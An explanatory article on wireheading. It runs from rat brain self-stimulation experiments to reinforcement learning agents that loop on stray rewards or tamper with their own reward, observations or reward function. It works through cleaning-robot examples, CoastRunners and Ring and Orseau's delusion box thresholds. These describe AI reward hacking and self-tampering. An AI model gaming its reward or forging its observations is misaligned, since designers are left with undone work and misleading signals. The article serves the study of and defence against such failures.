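# Wireheading as a policy for artificial agents: can an agent do best by stimulating its own reward?

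## What is wireheading, in an animal and in a machine?

Wireheading means raising one's own reward directly instead of achieving what the reward is meant to measure. The idea comes from neuroscience by way of science fiction. In the 1950s, experimenters implanted wires in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. Some rats pressed it thousands of times an hour. In artificial intelligence, a machine that chooses its actions by a numerical score might wirehead by changing the score itself, or the sensors and code that produce it, instead of doing its task.

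Writers disagree about how broadly to define wireheading. They also shift between several meanings of "best" when they ask whether wireheading is the best thing such a machine could do. Both problems are easier to see after looking at the rat experiments.

### The rats

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, meant to study a sleep-control area in the midbrain, but in one rat the electrode missed and landed in a nerve pathway of the forebrain. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, quotes his account of what followed. Olds put the rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A, and the rat kept going back there. At first he took this for curiosity, but on the second day he could draw the rat to corner B within five minutes by giving it a small shock for each step in that direction.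 After that he could steer it almost anywhere in the box. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms, where it received a shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and stopped there every time, without going on to the food.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever that sent current through an implanted electrode. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a blog post by neuroscientists, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for thirty minutes, and the experimenters counted the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They classed a site as rewarding if this share was higher with the current on, punishing if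 it was lower, and neutral if it was the same. They found sites of all three kinds. The rewarding effect was most striking in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, where they judged the current's control over behaviour as "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation".

The first rat to work a lever took two to five minutes to learn how. It then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

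Olds (1958), *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a review in *Science*, is the better source for rates at other sites. Without current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay where an animal looking out of the box would step, and about five times an hour or fewer after that. Rewarding current raised the count to 200 or more in the first hour. Electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often produced rates near 5,000 an hour, and electrodes in the tegmentum, part of the midbrain, as many as 7,000. One animal with an electrode just below the septal region pressed about 750 times an hour. The famous figures in the thousands therefore come from the hypothalamus and the midbrain, not from the septal sites named in the title of the 1954 paper. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal before it could get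 more.

The electrode's site also determined whether the animals ever had enough. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day, whether Olds gave it access for one hour or all 24. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to get brain current, and they endured far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal. Later experimenters reported that some rats starved while stimulating themselves.

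Doctors have since seen the same behaviour in people. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two patients and concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This hints that a person can want a stimulus without liking it. In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues reported on a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes their account of how she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, where it means a person addicted to current in the brain's pleasure centre.

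Wireheading in both rats and machines bypasses the usual route to reward. An animal ordinarily has to find food and eat it, and the food then acts on its reward system through the senses. An electrode stimulates that system directly. People built this bypass for the rats, attaching the electrode and putting a lever in the box. The worry about machines goes further, since it concerns an agent that finds or makes the shortcut itself while its designers expect it to be working.

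### A robot that cleans for a number

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns or plans its behaviour from rewards. A reward is a number and doesn't imply that the program feels anything. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2014) finds the comparison with human pleasure-seeking tempting but resists it because he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense.

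In the case of a robot that cleans a flat, the agent is the program that runs the robot, and everything else is its environment. Time is divided into steps of, say, one minute. At each step the flat is in some *state*, which consists of where the dirt is, where the robot is and how full its battery is. The agent receives only an *observation*, the latest picture from the robot's camera. It takes an *action*, such as driving forward, turning or vacuuming. The state then changes, and the agent receives a new picture and a *reward*. The designer wants a clean floor but has no instrument to measure whether it is clean, so the designer writes a short piece of code, the reward function, which returns 1 if the picture shows no dirt and 0 if it shows some.

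The robot's job, in the formal sense, is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The usual measure is the *return*:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ is the one after it, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps of delay adds about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the endless stream adds up to 100. The discount factor keeps an endless sum finite and determines how much the distant future counts.

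A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for every possible history of the robot's actions, pictures and rewards. "If there is dirt in the picture, drive to it and vacuum; otherwise turn left" is a policy. Since the robot cannot be sure what will happen, we compare policies by expected return, which is the sum of the returns in each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. This definition doesn't specify whose probabilities to use, which turns out to be important.

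Whether an agent wireheads can also depend on *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. A robot that learns purely from experience and has never covered its own camera has no data on how much reward that would bring, and it may go on cleaning for years for that reason alone. But a robot that plans using a good model of its own workings can calculate the reward from an act it has never tried.

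### Four ways to a high score

Suppose the robot collects plenty of reward and cleans very little. There are at least four ways for it to manage this.

In looping, the robot revisits a rewarding state in the world. It might find a corner behind the sofa where nobody walks and its camera never picks up any dirt, then stay there or keep coming back. The camera works, the picture is accurate, and the reward function does exactly what the designer wrote, but that function rewards the robot for staying in a clean corner. The standard example is a program trained on a boat-racing game, which kept circling one spot to collect a stray reward and never headed for the finish line. Olds's first rat looked much the same from the outside, repeatedly returning to corner A, although what it received there was electric current to its brain.

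An agent can replay the observation of a state that earns reward. A cleaning robot, for example, could store a picture of a clean floor and feed it into the channel from its camera, or glue a photograph over the lens. The reward function still applies its original rule correctly, but to a false picture. Yampolskiy calls this indirect wireheading. It is also called the delusion box problem, after an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

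The agent can write the reward number itself. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives its own example of a cleaning agent that finds where its memory holds the reward and puts the highest possible value there. After that, neither the floor nor the picture affects the reward. Of the four acts, this is the closest to the electrode.

The robot can also rewrite the reward function so that every picture scores 1, dirty or clean. The camera remains accurate, and the robot may know very well how dirty the flat is. This produces the same reward as writing the reward number directly, and people tend to lump the two together, but rewriting the function also changes how everything the agent does afterwards is scored. We therefore have to ask whether the agent used the old rule or the new one to judge the plan to make the change.

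Replaying, writing the number and rewriting the function are all tampering, because each changes the reward signal, the data behind it or the function that computes it. Looping leaves all of these alone. Both belong to reward hacking, the wider class of behaviour that scores highly without doing what the designer intended. (A loop need not be a hack at all. If the designer wants a robot that patrols one corridor all night, a robot that goes round and round the corridor is doing its job.)

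Looping and tampering are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A better reward function fixes looping. For example, rewarding the robot for dirt in the dustbag might remove its reason to favor the clean corner, though it may then find another loophole, such as emptying the bag and starting again. Tampering can persist even with a perfect reward function, because an agent that can overwrite the function's result doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the function.

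Looping and tampering are hard to tell apart around the sensors. A robot that points its camera at the ceiling seems to be looping, because it gets a true picture with no dirt in it. A robot with tape over its lens also gets a picture with no dirt in it, but it seems to be tampering. A robot that parks with its lens against a white wall is harder to classify. Majha and colleagues call the boundary between the state of the world and the observation a difficult modelling choice, and settle loosely on counting as observation whatever part of the world directly affects the sensors. On that reading, parking against the wall is probably tampering too, which seems slightly odd because the robot has only moved.

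They also show that which acts benefit the agent depends on how its reward is determined. They draw the agent and its parts as a diagram, with arrows showing what influences what. False pictures greatly benefit the robot if its reward depends on the pictures, which they consider the realistic case, but do nothing for it if the reward depends directly on the state of the floor. One could instead compute the reward from the robot's beliefs about the floor. Covering the lens would then be useless, since a black picture is no evidence that the dirt has gone. But the beliefs and the routine that updates them are also stored in memory, so a robot able to edit its memory could change either. Adding the sensors' mapping from world to picture brings the taxonomy to six targets for tampering, compared with three in the cleaning robot example above.

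### Where authors draw the line

Yampolskiy uses the term wireheading broadly. He generally describes it as triggering the reward system directly instead of acting on the environment, yet his list of dangerous scenarios includes an "infinite loop of reward collecting", in which a system finds a simple action that brings a reward and repeats it endlessly. Such looping doesn't fit his description, because the simple action may well be an action on the environment. He adds that, under a still looser definition, human life is full of wireheading, such as counterfeit money, bought product reviews, and students who break into the school's computer to change their grades. Machine examples were much harder to find when he wrote, and both of his historical ones come from a single program, Eurisko.

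Majha and colleagues define wireheading narrowly, as an agent corrupting its own internal structure to get maximal reward without solving the designer's problem. They class the boat that circles for points as specification gaming, and conjecture that these are the only two kinds of misalignment. The distinction is useful, but the conjecture seems too neat, because it is unclear where to put a robot that learned the wrong lesson from its training despite having a sound reward function.

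Their formal definition starts from an idealised agent that they call *dualistic*. Its actions affect the state of the world and nothing else, so it has no way to touch its own observations, rewards or beliefs. Any agent that can touch them is *partially embedded*. Let $q$ be an environment, $\Pi_D(q)$ the set of policies for the dualistic agent there, and $\Pi_P(q)$ the set for the partially embedded one. A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if

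$$\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$$

in every environment except some trivial ones. It is *strongly* wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common, in which case it always wireheads. In plain words: imagine the same agent with its own insides out of reach, and if it would then behave differently, it is open to wireheading.

This test looks only at behaviour, so it needs no account of what goes on inside the agent, and Majha and colleagues could try it on small simulated agents. It has two weaknesses. First, the formal statement compares sets of policies without making clear whether these are the policies an agent *could* follow or the ones it *would* choose. Only the second reading, which the paper's abstract uses, makes the definition interesting, because on the first every agent with access to its own memory counts as vulnerable, however little use it has for that access. Second,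 as Majha and colleagues concede, the definition includes some changes that a designer would welcome. A robot that wipes a smear off its own lens counts as wireheading because it is changing its observations and not the floor, even though it is only improving its eyesight.

The most workable convention defines wireheading strictly, as tampering that raises an agent's reward instead of what the reward was meant to measure. Wiping a lens therefore doesn't count, and looping is a related behaviour with its own name. Looser usage is common, so when somebody claims that an AI system "wireheads", one should check whether anything happened to the reward signal at all.

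### Optimal by whose standard?

Majha and colleagues write that "as far as a reinforcement learner is concerned," wireheading is "almost by definition" the most sensible thing to do. Whether that is right depends on what "optimal policy" means, and the term is used for at least three different standards.

One standard is the agent's *expected reward given its beliefs*. It uses the agent's own probabilities, right or wrong, and is the standard to use when predicting what a planning agent will do. A second is the *reward the agent will in fact get*, or, where the world contains real chance, the average it would get under the true odds. The agent may have no way of knowing this figure. A third is the *designer's purpose*, in this case a clean floor. The robot's machinery computes expected reward, more or less well, but it need not contain anything that represents the designer's purpose.

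A made-up example with a discount factor of 0.9 shows how far apart the standards can be. People keep walking dirt into the flat, so a robot that cleans diligently has a spotless picture 60% of the time, and its expected return is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot then finds a memory address that looks like where its reward is stored. It believes there is a 0.8 probability that writing there will fix the reward at 1 forever, for a return of 10, and a 0.2 probability that the address belongs to something else and writing there will leave it with no reward ever again. The expected return from writing is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so tampering is optimal by the robot's beliefs.

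If the address is wrong, the robot tampers and gets no reward, when cleaning would have earned it 6. Its choice was bad as measured by actual reward, although it made no mistake in its reasoning. If the address is right, the robot does very well by both its own beliefs and actual reward. The designer is left with a dirty floor in either case. Yampolskiy similarly argues that false observations maximise utility according to the reward function, but not according to an outside observer who cares about the real world.

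The robot can also underestimate the return from tampering. If it has the right address but assigns a probability of only 0.2 to a write there working, its expected return from tampering falls to 2, and it cleans instead. It does so only because it doesn't know that tampering would return 10, so a designer who sees the clean floor may wrongly conclude that the reward function is good. One exploratory write to that address would be enough to change the robot's behaviour permanently.

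## When does repeating one rewarding state beat doing the task?

In a simple enough world, there is always an optimal policy that ends in a loop, even when the reward is exactly right and the agent does its job perfectly. So looping, which leaves the reward signal intact, is not necessarily a malfunction, though it looks like one.

### Why optimal paths end in cycles

Take a world with finitely many states and actions and no randomness, where a given action in a given state always pays the same. Let $V(s)$ be the highest return an agent can get starting from state $s$. It makes no difference how the agent came to be in $s$, since the same moves are open to it and they pay the same rewards either way. So in each state the agent can pick an action $a$ that maximises

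$$r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for the action and $s'$ is the state it leads to. An agent that does this at every step really does get $V(s)$. After $k$ steps, the discounted reward it has collected plus $\gamma^k$ times the best return still open to it adds up to exactly the $V$ it started with, and the second part shrinks to nothing as $k$ grows. A rule that looks only at the current state is therefore optimal.

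If the world has $N$ states, then after at most $N$ steps the agent returns to a state it has already visited. It takes the same action as before and the world responds in the same way, so the agent repeats the same loop forever, which is one step long if the agent rests in a single state.

This result is weaker than it sounds. It guarantees that at least one optimal policy ends in a loop, but other equally good policies may never settle into one. The state also has to include everything that affects the future. A flat with 100 floor tiles, each clean or dirty, has $2^{100}$ arrangements of dirt, so a cleaning robot's loop could be far longer than its working life. Chance also disrupts exact repetition, although an agent in a finite random world still ends up moving among a set of states that it keeps revisiting.

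Circling is not evidence of misbehaviour in the night-watch robot on its corridor or in any other agent; what matters is which loop yields the most reward.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose a loop pays $c$ after a delay of $n$ steps, and again every $n$ steps after that. Call its return $S$. After the first $n$ steps the agent receives $c$ and then faces the same endless loop again, so $S = \gamma^n (c + S)$, which gives

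$$S = \frac{c\,\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}$$

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for sweeping the hall, which takes 20 steps, and the hall is dirty again as soon as it finishes. The designer also gives it 0.1 for picking up a toy, and the robot can drop the toy and pick it up again every two steps. The last row of the table uses a smaller toy bonus.

| Policy | Average reward per step | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return, γ = 0.999 |
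|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy loop, 0.1 every 2 steps | 0.05 | 0.43 | 4.93 | 49.93 |
| Sweep once, then stop | falls to 0 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Sweep forever, 1 every 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.14 | 4.49 | 49.48 |
| Stingy toy loop, 0.08 every 2 steps | 0.04 | 0.34 | 3.94 | 39.94 |

At γ = 0.99, the toy loop has a discounted return of 4.93, compared with 4.49 for sweeping forever. Both average 0.05 reward per step, so the difference comes entirely from discounting. The toy gives some reward almost at once, while the hall gives none for 20 steps. As γ approaches 1, the gap settles at about 0.45 while both returns grow without limit, so a very patient agent would be almost indifferent between them. An impatient agent can prefer a loop even if its average reward is lower. The stingy toy loop loses to sweeping at γ = 0.99 but easily beats it at 0.9, with the crossover at roughly 0.976.

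The designer could increase the reward for sweeping the hall. At γ = 0.99, a reward of about 1.10 per sweep makes sweeping forever worth as much as the toy loop. The same reward is enough if the hall needs sweeping only once and the robot can play with the toy afterwards. But if the run ends when the hall is finished, as is common, the robot gives up the whole toy loop by finishing, and the reward has to be about 6.02.

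A loop is also worth less the farther away it is, because its return is multiplied by $\gamma^m$ if the agent needs $m$ steps to reach it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop 69 steps away is worth about half as much as the same loop close by, so the best policy may be to repeat a nearby loop with a lower return.

Yampolskiy takes his "infinite loop of reward collecting" from a 2011 work by Mahoney, and it is a general form of the worry about the toy. A system with a legitimate final goal may never reach it because it keeps collecting partial reward for something that was only meant as a means. He compares the system to the people and automated scripts that farm points in online games. He also describes it as stuck in a local maximum, meaning a policy that small changes only make worse although a much better one exists. That description doesn't fit the toy, whose loop at γ = 0.99 is the best policy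 available. An agent in a local maximum would do better if it explored more, but more exploration would only help the robot find the loop sooner.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished its race. It seems to be the same kind of case as the toy. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

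The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players', and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. The fault was therefore in the score, not the learning, although OpenAI didn't show that circling was the best possible policy.

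In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame badly designed reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant one. This stretches the term a little, since OpenAI says the targets were how the game itself kept score. More usefully, they point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, so getting the reward right matters more as algorithms improve.

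OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to complete the course. It also suggested having people rate the agent's runs, and thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Its third idea was to train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward, though it warned that an agent could extrapolate badly, for instance by treating driving off the road as minor in a setting where it is serious. All three replace the score with another source of information about what people want. A designer can instead keep the reward and remove its loops by more mechanical methods.

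### Bonuses that cancel

The bicycle case is older than the boat case and involves shaping in the strict sense. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing stage. At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the change in lean, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the bars and whether to shift its weight. The only signal was a punishment for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average the agents fell about 500 times before they learned to balance, and Randløv stopped training once an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

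A reward like that creates no bad loop, because the agent does best by riding the bicycle forever without falling, which is what the designer wanted. The trouble came when the bicycle also had to reach a goal that was too far away to reach by luck, so the agent was given rewards along the way. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts that when the bicycle earned reward for moving towards the goal, it rode in small circles and never arrived. The same paper describes a football-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. The paper calls the bicycle's reward infinite, but with any discounting the total is finite.

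A circle takes the bicycle towards the goal on one side and away from it on the other. It can only pay if approaching earns more than retreating costs. This suggests the remedy, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for states closer to the goal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens it to a topographic map that guides the agent towards the peaks. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

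$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For a loop through three states A, B and C, with each bonus discounted by its delay, the total is

$$[\gamma\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)] = (\gamma^3-1)\,\Phi(A)$$

The potentials of B and C cancel. The right-hand side is exactly zero without discounting, but discounting leaves a small remainder that it seems an agent might exploit.

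A potential-based bonus can't make repeating one rewarding state beat doing the task. Consider a robot in cell 3 of a corridor of numbered cells, where each cell's potential is its number and γ = 0.99. A naive bonus of 1 for each step forward, with no charge for stepping back, makes shuffling between cells 3 and 4 worth about 50 in discounted total. The potential-based bonus is γ times the new cell's potential minus the old cell's, so the step forward earns 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 and the step back earns 0.99 × 3 − 4 = −1.03. Shuffling forever then has a discounted total of −3. Standing still forever earns −0.03 a step, which has the same total. If the robot instead steps to cell 4 and then to the goal, where the run ends and the potential is 0 by convention, it collects 0.96 + 0.99 × (0 − 4) = −3. Every path from cell 3 that runs forever or ends at a terminal state has this same total, the negative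 of the starting cell's potential, so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of shaping bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer doesn't know how the environment works. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, uses much the same cancellation to cap the reward an agent can earn by relieving its own simulated needs.

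### What the cancellation leaves open

Potential-based shaping only guarantees that the bonus adds no new loop that an agent can exploit for reward. If the original reward already has such a loop, the optimal policy stays as bad as before. Adding a potential-based bonus to the CoastRunners score would still have left circling the lagoon more rewarding than finishing the race.

It also guarantees nothing about learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with small agents that had to cross a 9 × 9 grid within 324 steps, through a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava. The agents had no memory and saw only a small patch of grid around them. The experimenters fixed their main comparisons in advance and changed only the reward.

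One group of agents received a naive bonus for any step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away again. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar put the value of doing so forever at about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task. On the wall task, agents given the same distance signal in potential-based form finished with a 97% success rate, and agents with no bonus reached 100%.

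Some agents with a proper potential also looped. With a smaller field of view and a potential based on the shortest path, 3 of 10 runs on the wall task never learned and went round in circles, while all 10 runs without a bonus learned. A likely cause was the remainder from discounting. Because these potentials were negative, the remainder gave the agent a small reward at every step, even for turning on the spot, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. But when the experimenters shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized, 2 of 10 runs still failed, and they leave the cause open. These agents looped even though looping was not optimal, which is much closer to Yampolskiy's local maximum, and watching an agent circle isn't enough to tell this problem from one where looping is optimal.

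The potential also gave a large bonus for a step that ended the episode, even a step into lava, because it was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gave an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forwards gave about 0.12. The bonuses even out over the whole episode, but an agent in early training hasn't learned that yet. In the first 500,000 steps, agents with the straight-line potential and the larger view died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents without a bonus.

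The designer also has to find a suitable potential, which can be hard. A straight-line distance can lead an agent into a wall, a shortest-path distance needs a map, and much useful advice, such as "don't brake on the bend", is hard to express as one number per state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful work in robotics has relied on simpler, direct bonuses that lack this guarantee.

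### Paying less for repetition

A designer can instead attack repetition itself. Suppose each pick-up of the toy pays a fraction $d$ of what the last one paid. The loop's return becomes

$$\frac{c\,\gamma^n}{1-d\,\gamma^n}$$

With $d$ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the value of the toy loop drops from 4.93 to 0.19, well below the 0.82 for sweeping the hall once. With $d$ = 0.9, the loop is still worth 0.83, slightly more than sweeping, so a gentle decline may not be enough to make the task the better choice.

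The drawback is that some tasks ought to be repeated. If the designer applies the same halving to the hall, the eleventh sweep earns about a thousandth of the reward for the first, and the robot loses nearly all reason to keep the hall clean. The designer has to decide in advance which repetitions are work and which are play, and someone who could do that reliably might not have put a bonus on the toy. Letting the reward recover over time sets a minimum length for the loop but doesn't remove the incentive to repeat it. CoastRunners had a similar rule, in which a target disappeared when the boat hit it and came back later, and the agent timed its laps to match.

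*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and penalizes the agent for going in circles. The action that closes a loop incurs a penalty of 1 the first time, and the total penalty grows with every repeat. This seems reasonable for improving exploration, which is the paper's aim, but it would be a bad permanent rule for the night-watch robot.

Both schemes make the reward depend on the agent's history. The argument that an optimal policy needs only the current state then works only if the state includes a record of past visits, and an agent without such a record will find that the same action pays differently for no visible reason. (A falling reward is a crude form of boredom. Whether boredom would also protect an agent from danger is a separate question.)

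Giving a reward only once is the extreme case of a falling reward. The toy then yields a single reward worth about 0.098. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) used one-time rewards for an agent that found its way through street-level photographs. The agent arrived when it came within 100 metres of its goal. From 200 metres it began to receive early rewards, which rose as it got closer (at 150 metres, half the reward for arriving). To stop the agent from collecting these repeatedly around the goal, the designers gave them only once per location, and only when the distance was shrinking. This removed the loop, but a longer route past more locations could still earn slightly more than a short one, so the researchers reported only the rewards for arriving. One-time rewards also require a record of which have already been given, and with 50 rewarded places there are $2^{50}$ possible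 records, or about $10^{15}$. Like falling rewards, they are useless for a floor that gets dirty again.

The last option is to fix the length of the episode. This limits the total reward from a loop, but the loop can still earn more than the task. Suppose the episode lasts at most 100 steps, sweeping the hall now gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and the toy gives the same reward as before. Without discounting, sweeping straight away earns 2 and playing with the toy to the end earns 5. The best plan is to play for 80 steps and sweep in the last 20, for a total of 6. The three plans rank in the same order with a discount factor of 0.99. The robot therefore sweeps the hall as late as it can, and a designer who checks only whether the hall was swept will see nothing wrong.

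To make the robot start at once, the designer would have to cut the episode to barely more than the 20 steps the job needs, and a beginner that takes 40 could not finish. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, agents with the naive bonus kept looping until they reached the 324-step limit. A short episode also removes any reason for the agent to take account of what happens after it ends. That is harmless in a game, but a household robot that runs for years has no natural endpoint. If the designer ends the episode every evening, the robot has no reason to charge its battery for the morning.

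## Would an ideal reward maximiser seize its own reward signal?

Designing a reward more carefully does nothing to prevent tampering, and we can't tell whether tampering would increase a learner's reward by watching one that has never tried it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, avoid this problem by asking what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

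### An agent that considers every computable world

The argument starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations, each of which includes a reward. It considers every such program and discards those that contradict its history. Each remaining program gets a weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits, so simpler worlds count for more. If two programs fit the history equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.

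For each possible action, AIXI calculates the return under each remaining program, assuming it will choose as well as possible at every later step, and averages the results by the programs' weights. It then takes the action with the highest expected return. In Ring and Orseau's version, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent sums them over a fixed number of future steps without discounting. Their argument also holds for other ways of weighting the future.

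No computer could run AIXI. Ring and Orseau accept this because they are studying theoretical limits, and no computable agent can guarantee finding the optimal strategy. If AIXI tampers with its reward signal, we therefore can't attribute that to bad reasoning.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, argue that ideal reward maximisers are worth studying because any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to ideal reasoning. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions about practical systems from these results. Neural networks update their expectations imperfectly, and some agents learn only how much reward to expect from each action, without planning from an explicit model of the world.

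### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau place their delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves its input unchanged. A cleaning robot could replace it with a program that turns every picture into one of a spotless floor, or with one that leaves the picture alone and sets the reward to 1. The box represents any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

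The agent doesn't know at first that part of its action programs a box. It has to learn this, and Ring and Orseau assume it has already explored enough to make the box's existence as probable as their argument needs.

Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. If the agent programs the box to return a reward of 1 and the box exists, it gets 1 at every step. If there is no box, suppose the worst, that the attempt earns nothing. Using the box is then worth at least $P$ per step. For an agent that leaves the box alone, suppose the best, that a world without a box would pay a perfect 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is then worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent is certain to prefer the box once

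$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, once}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The table compares this threshold with a less extreme case, in which the agent earns $\bar r$ without the box whether or not the box exists, and still earns nothing from a failed attempt. In that case, the box is the better choice when $P$ exceeds $\bar r$.

| Expected reward without the box, $\bar r$ | Certain to use the box above this $P$ | Break-even $P$ in the less extreme case |
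|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

The formula gives a probability above which the agent is guaranteed to use the box. Ring and Orseau say the agent does so "no later than" this point, and it may well start earlier. For example, an agent that earns nothing from its task ought to try the box at any odds, although its threshold under the formula is 50%. The robot that earned 0.6 per step by cleaning and put a probability of 0.8 on having found its reward's memory address was past both thresholds.

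At $\bar r = 0.9$ the two columns almost agree. An agent that does very well at its real task has little to gain from the box, and it needs to be about 90% sure before it gives up that task. A high-reward task therefore delays tampering but doesn't prevent it. The threshold stays below 1 for any $\bar r$ below 1, and an agent that keeps learning about a box that really exists can get arbitrarily close to certainty. Only an agent that already expects perfect reward from its task has no reason to switch.

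Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, would not stop the agent from using the box. That seems right, since a proof would confirm that the box raises the agent's expected reward.

### Three agents without a reward

If the reward signal is the problem, one possible fix is to build an agent without one. Ring and Orseau give the same box to three other ideal agents, which differ from AIXI only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

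The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and every step of delay halves the value of success. It judges success by its observations, so if the goal is a picture of a clean floor, it can either clean the floor or have the box produce the picture. When the real task takes $l$ steps and the forged observations take $k$, the agent will use the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{k-l}$, and may do so at lower values. With one step to forge the picture and six to clean the floor, this threshold is 1/32, or about 3%. This agent is much easier to tempt than the reward maximiser, because each step saved doubles the value of success.

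The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Each error rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities by weight, so the agent makes fewer errors learning that it has a box than learning exactly which world it lives in. Suppose the true world has a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$, while all worlds with a box together have $2^{-50}$. The agent may then make about 1,000 errors before it can predict the true world, but only about 50 before it is confident that it has a box. It then programs the box to show something predictable, such as the same picture forever, and makes no more errors.

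The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, so it does best when observations surprise it. It learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has programmed the box to show, except that it has a box, and while the box is running it can't collect more informative ones. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use" the box. They argue this for the version that already knows the true environment, and only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

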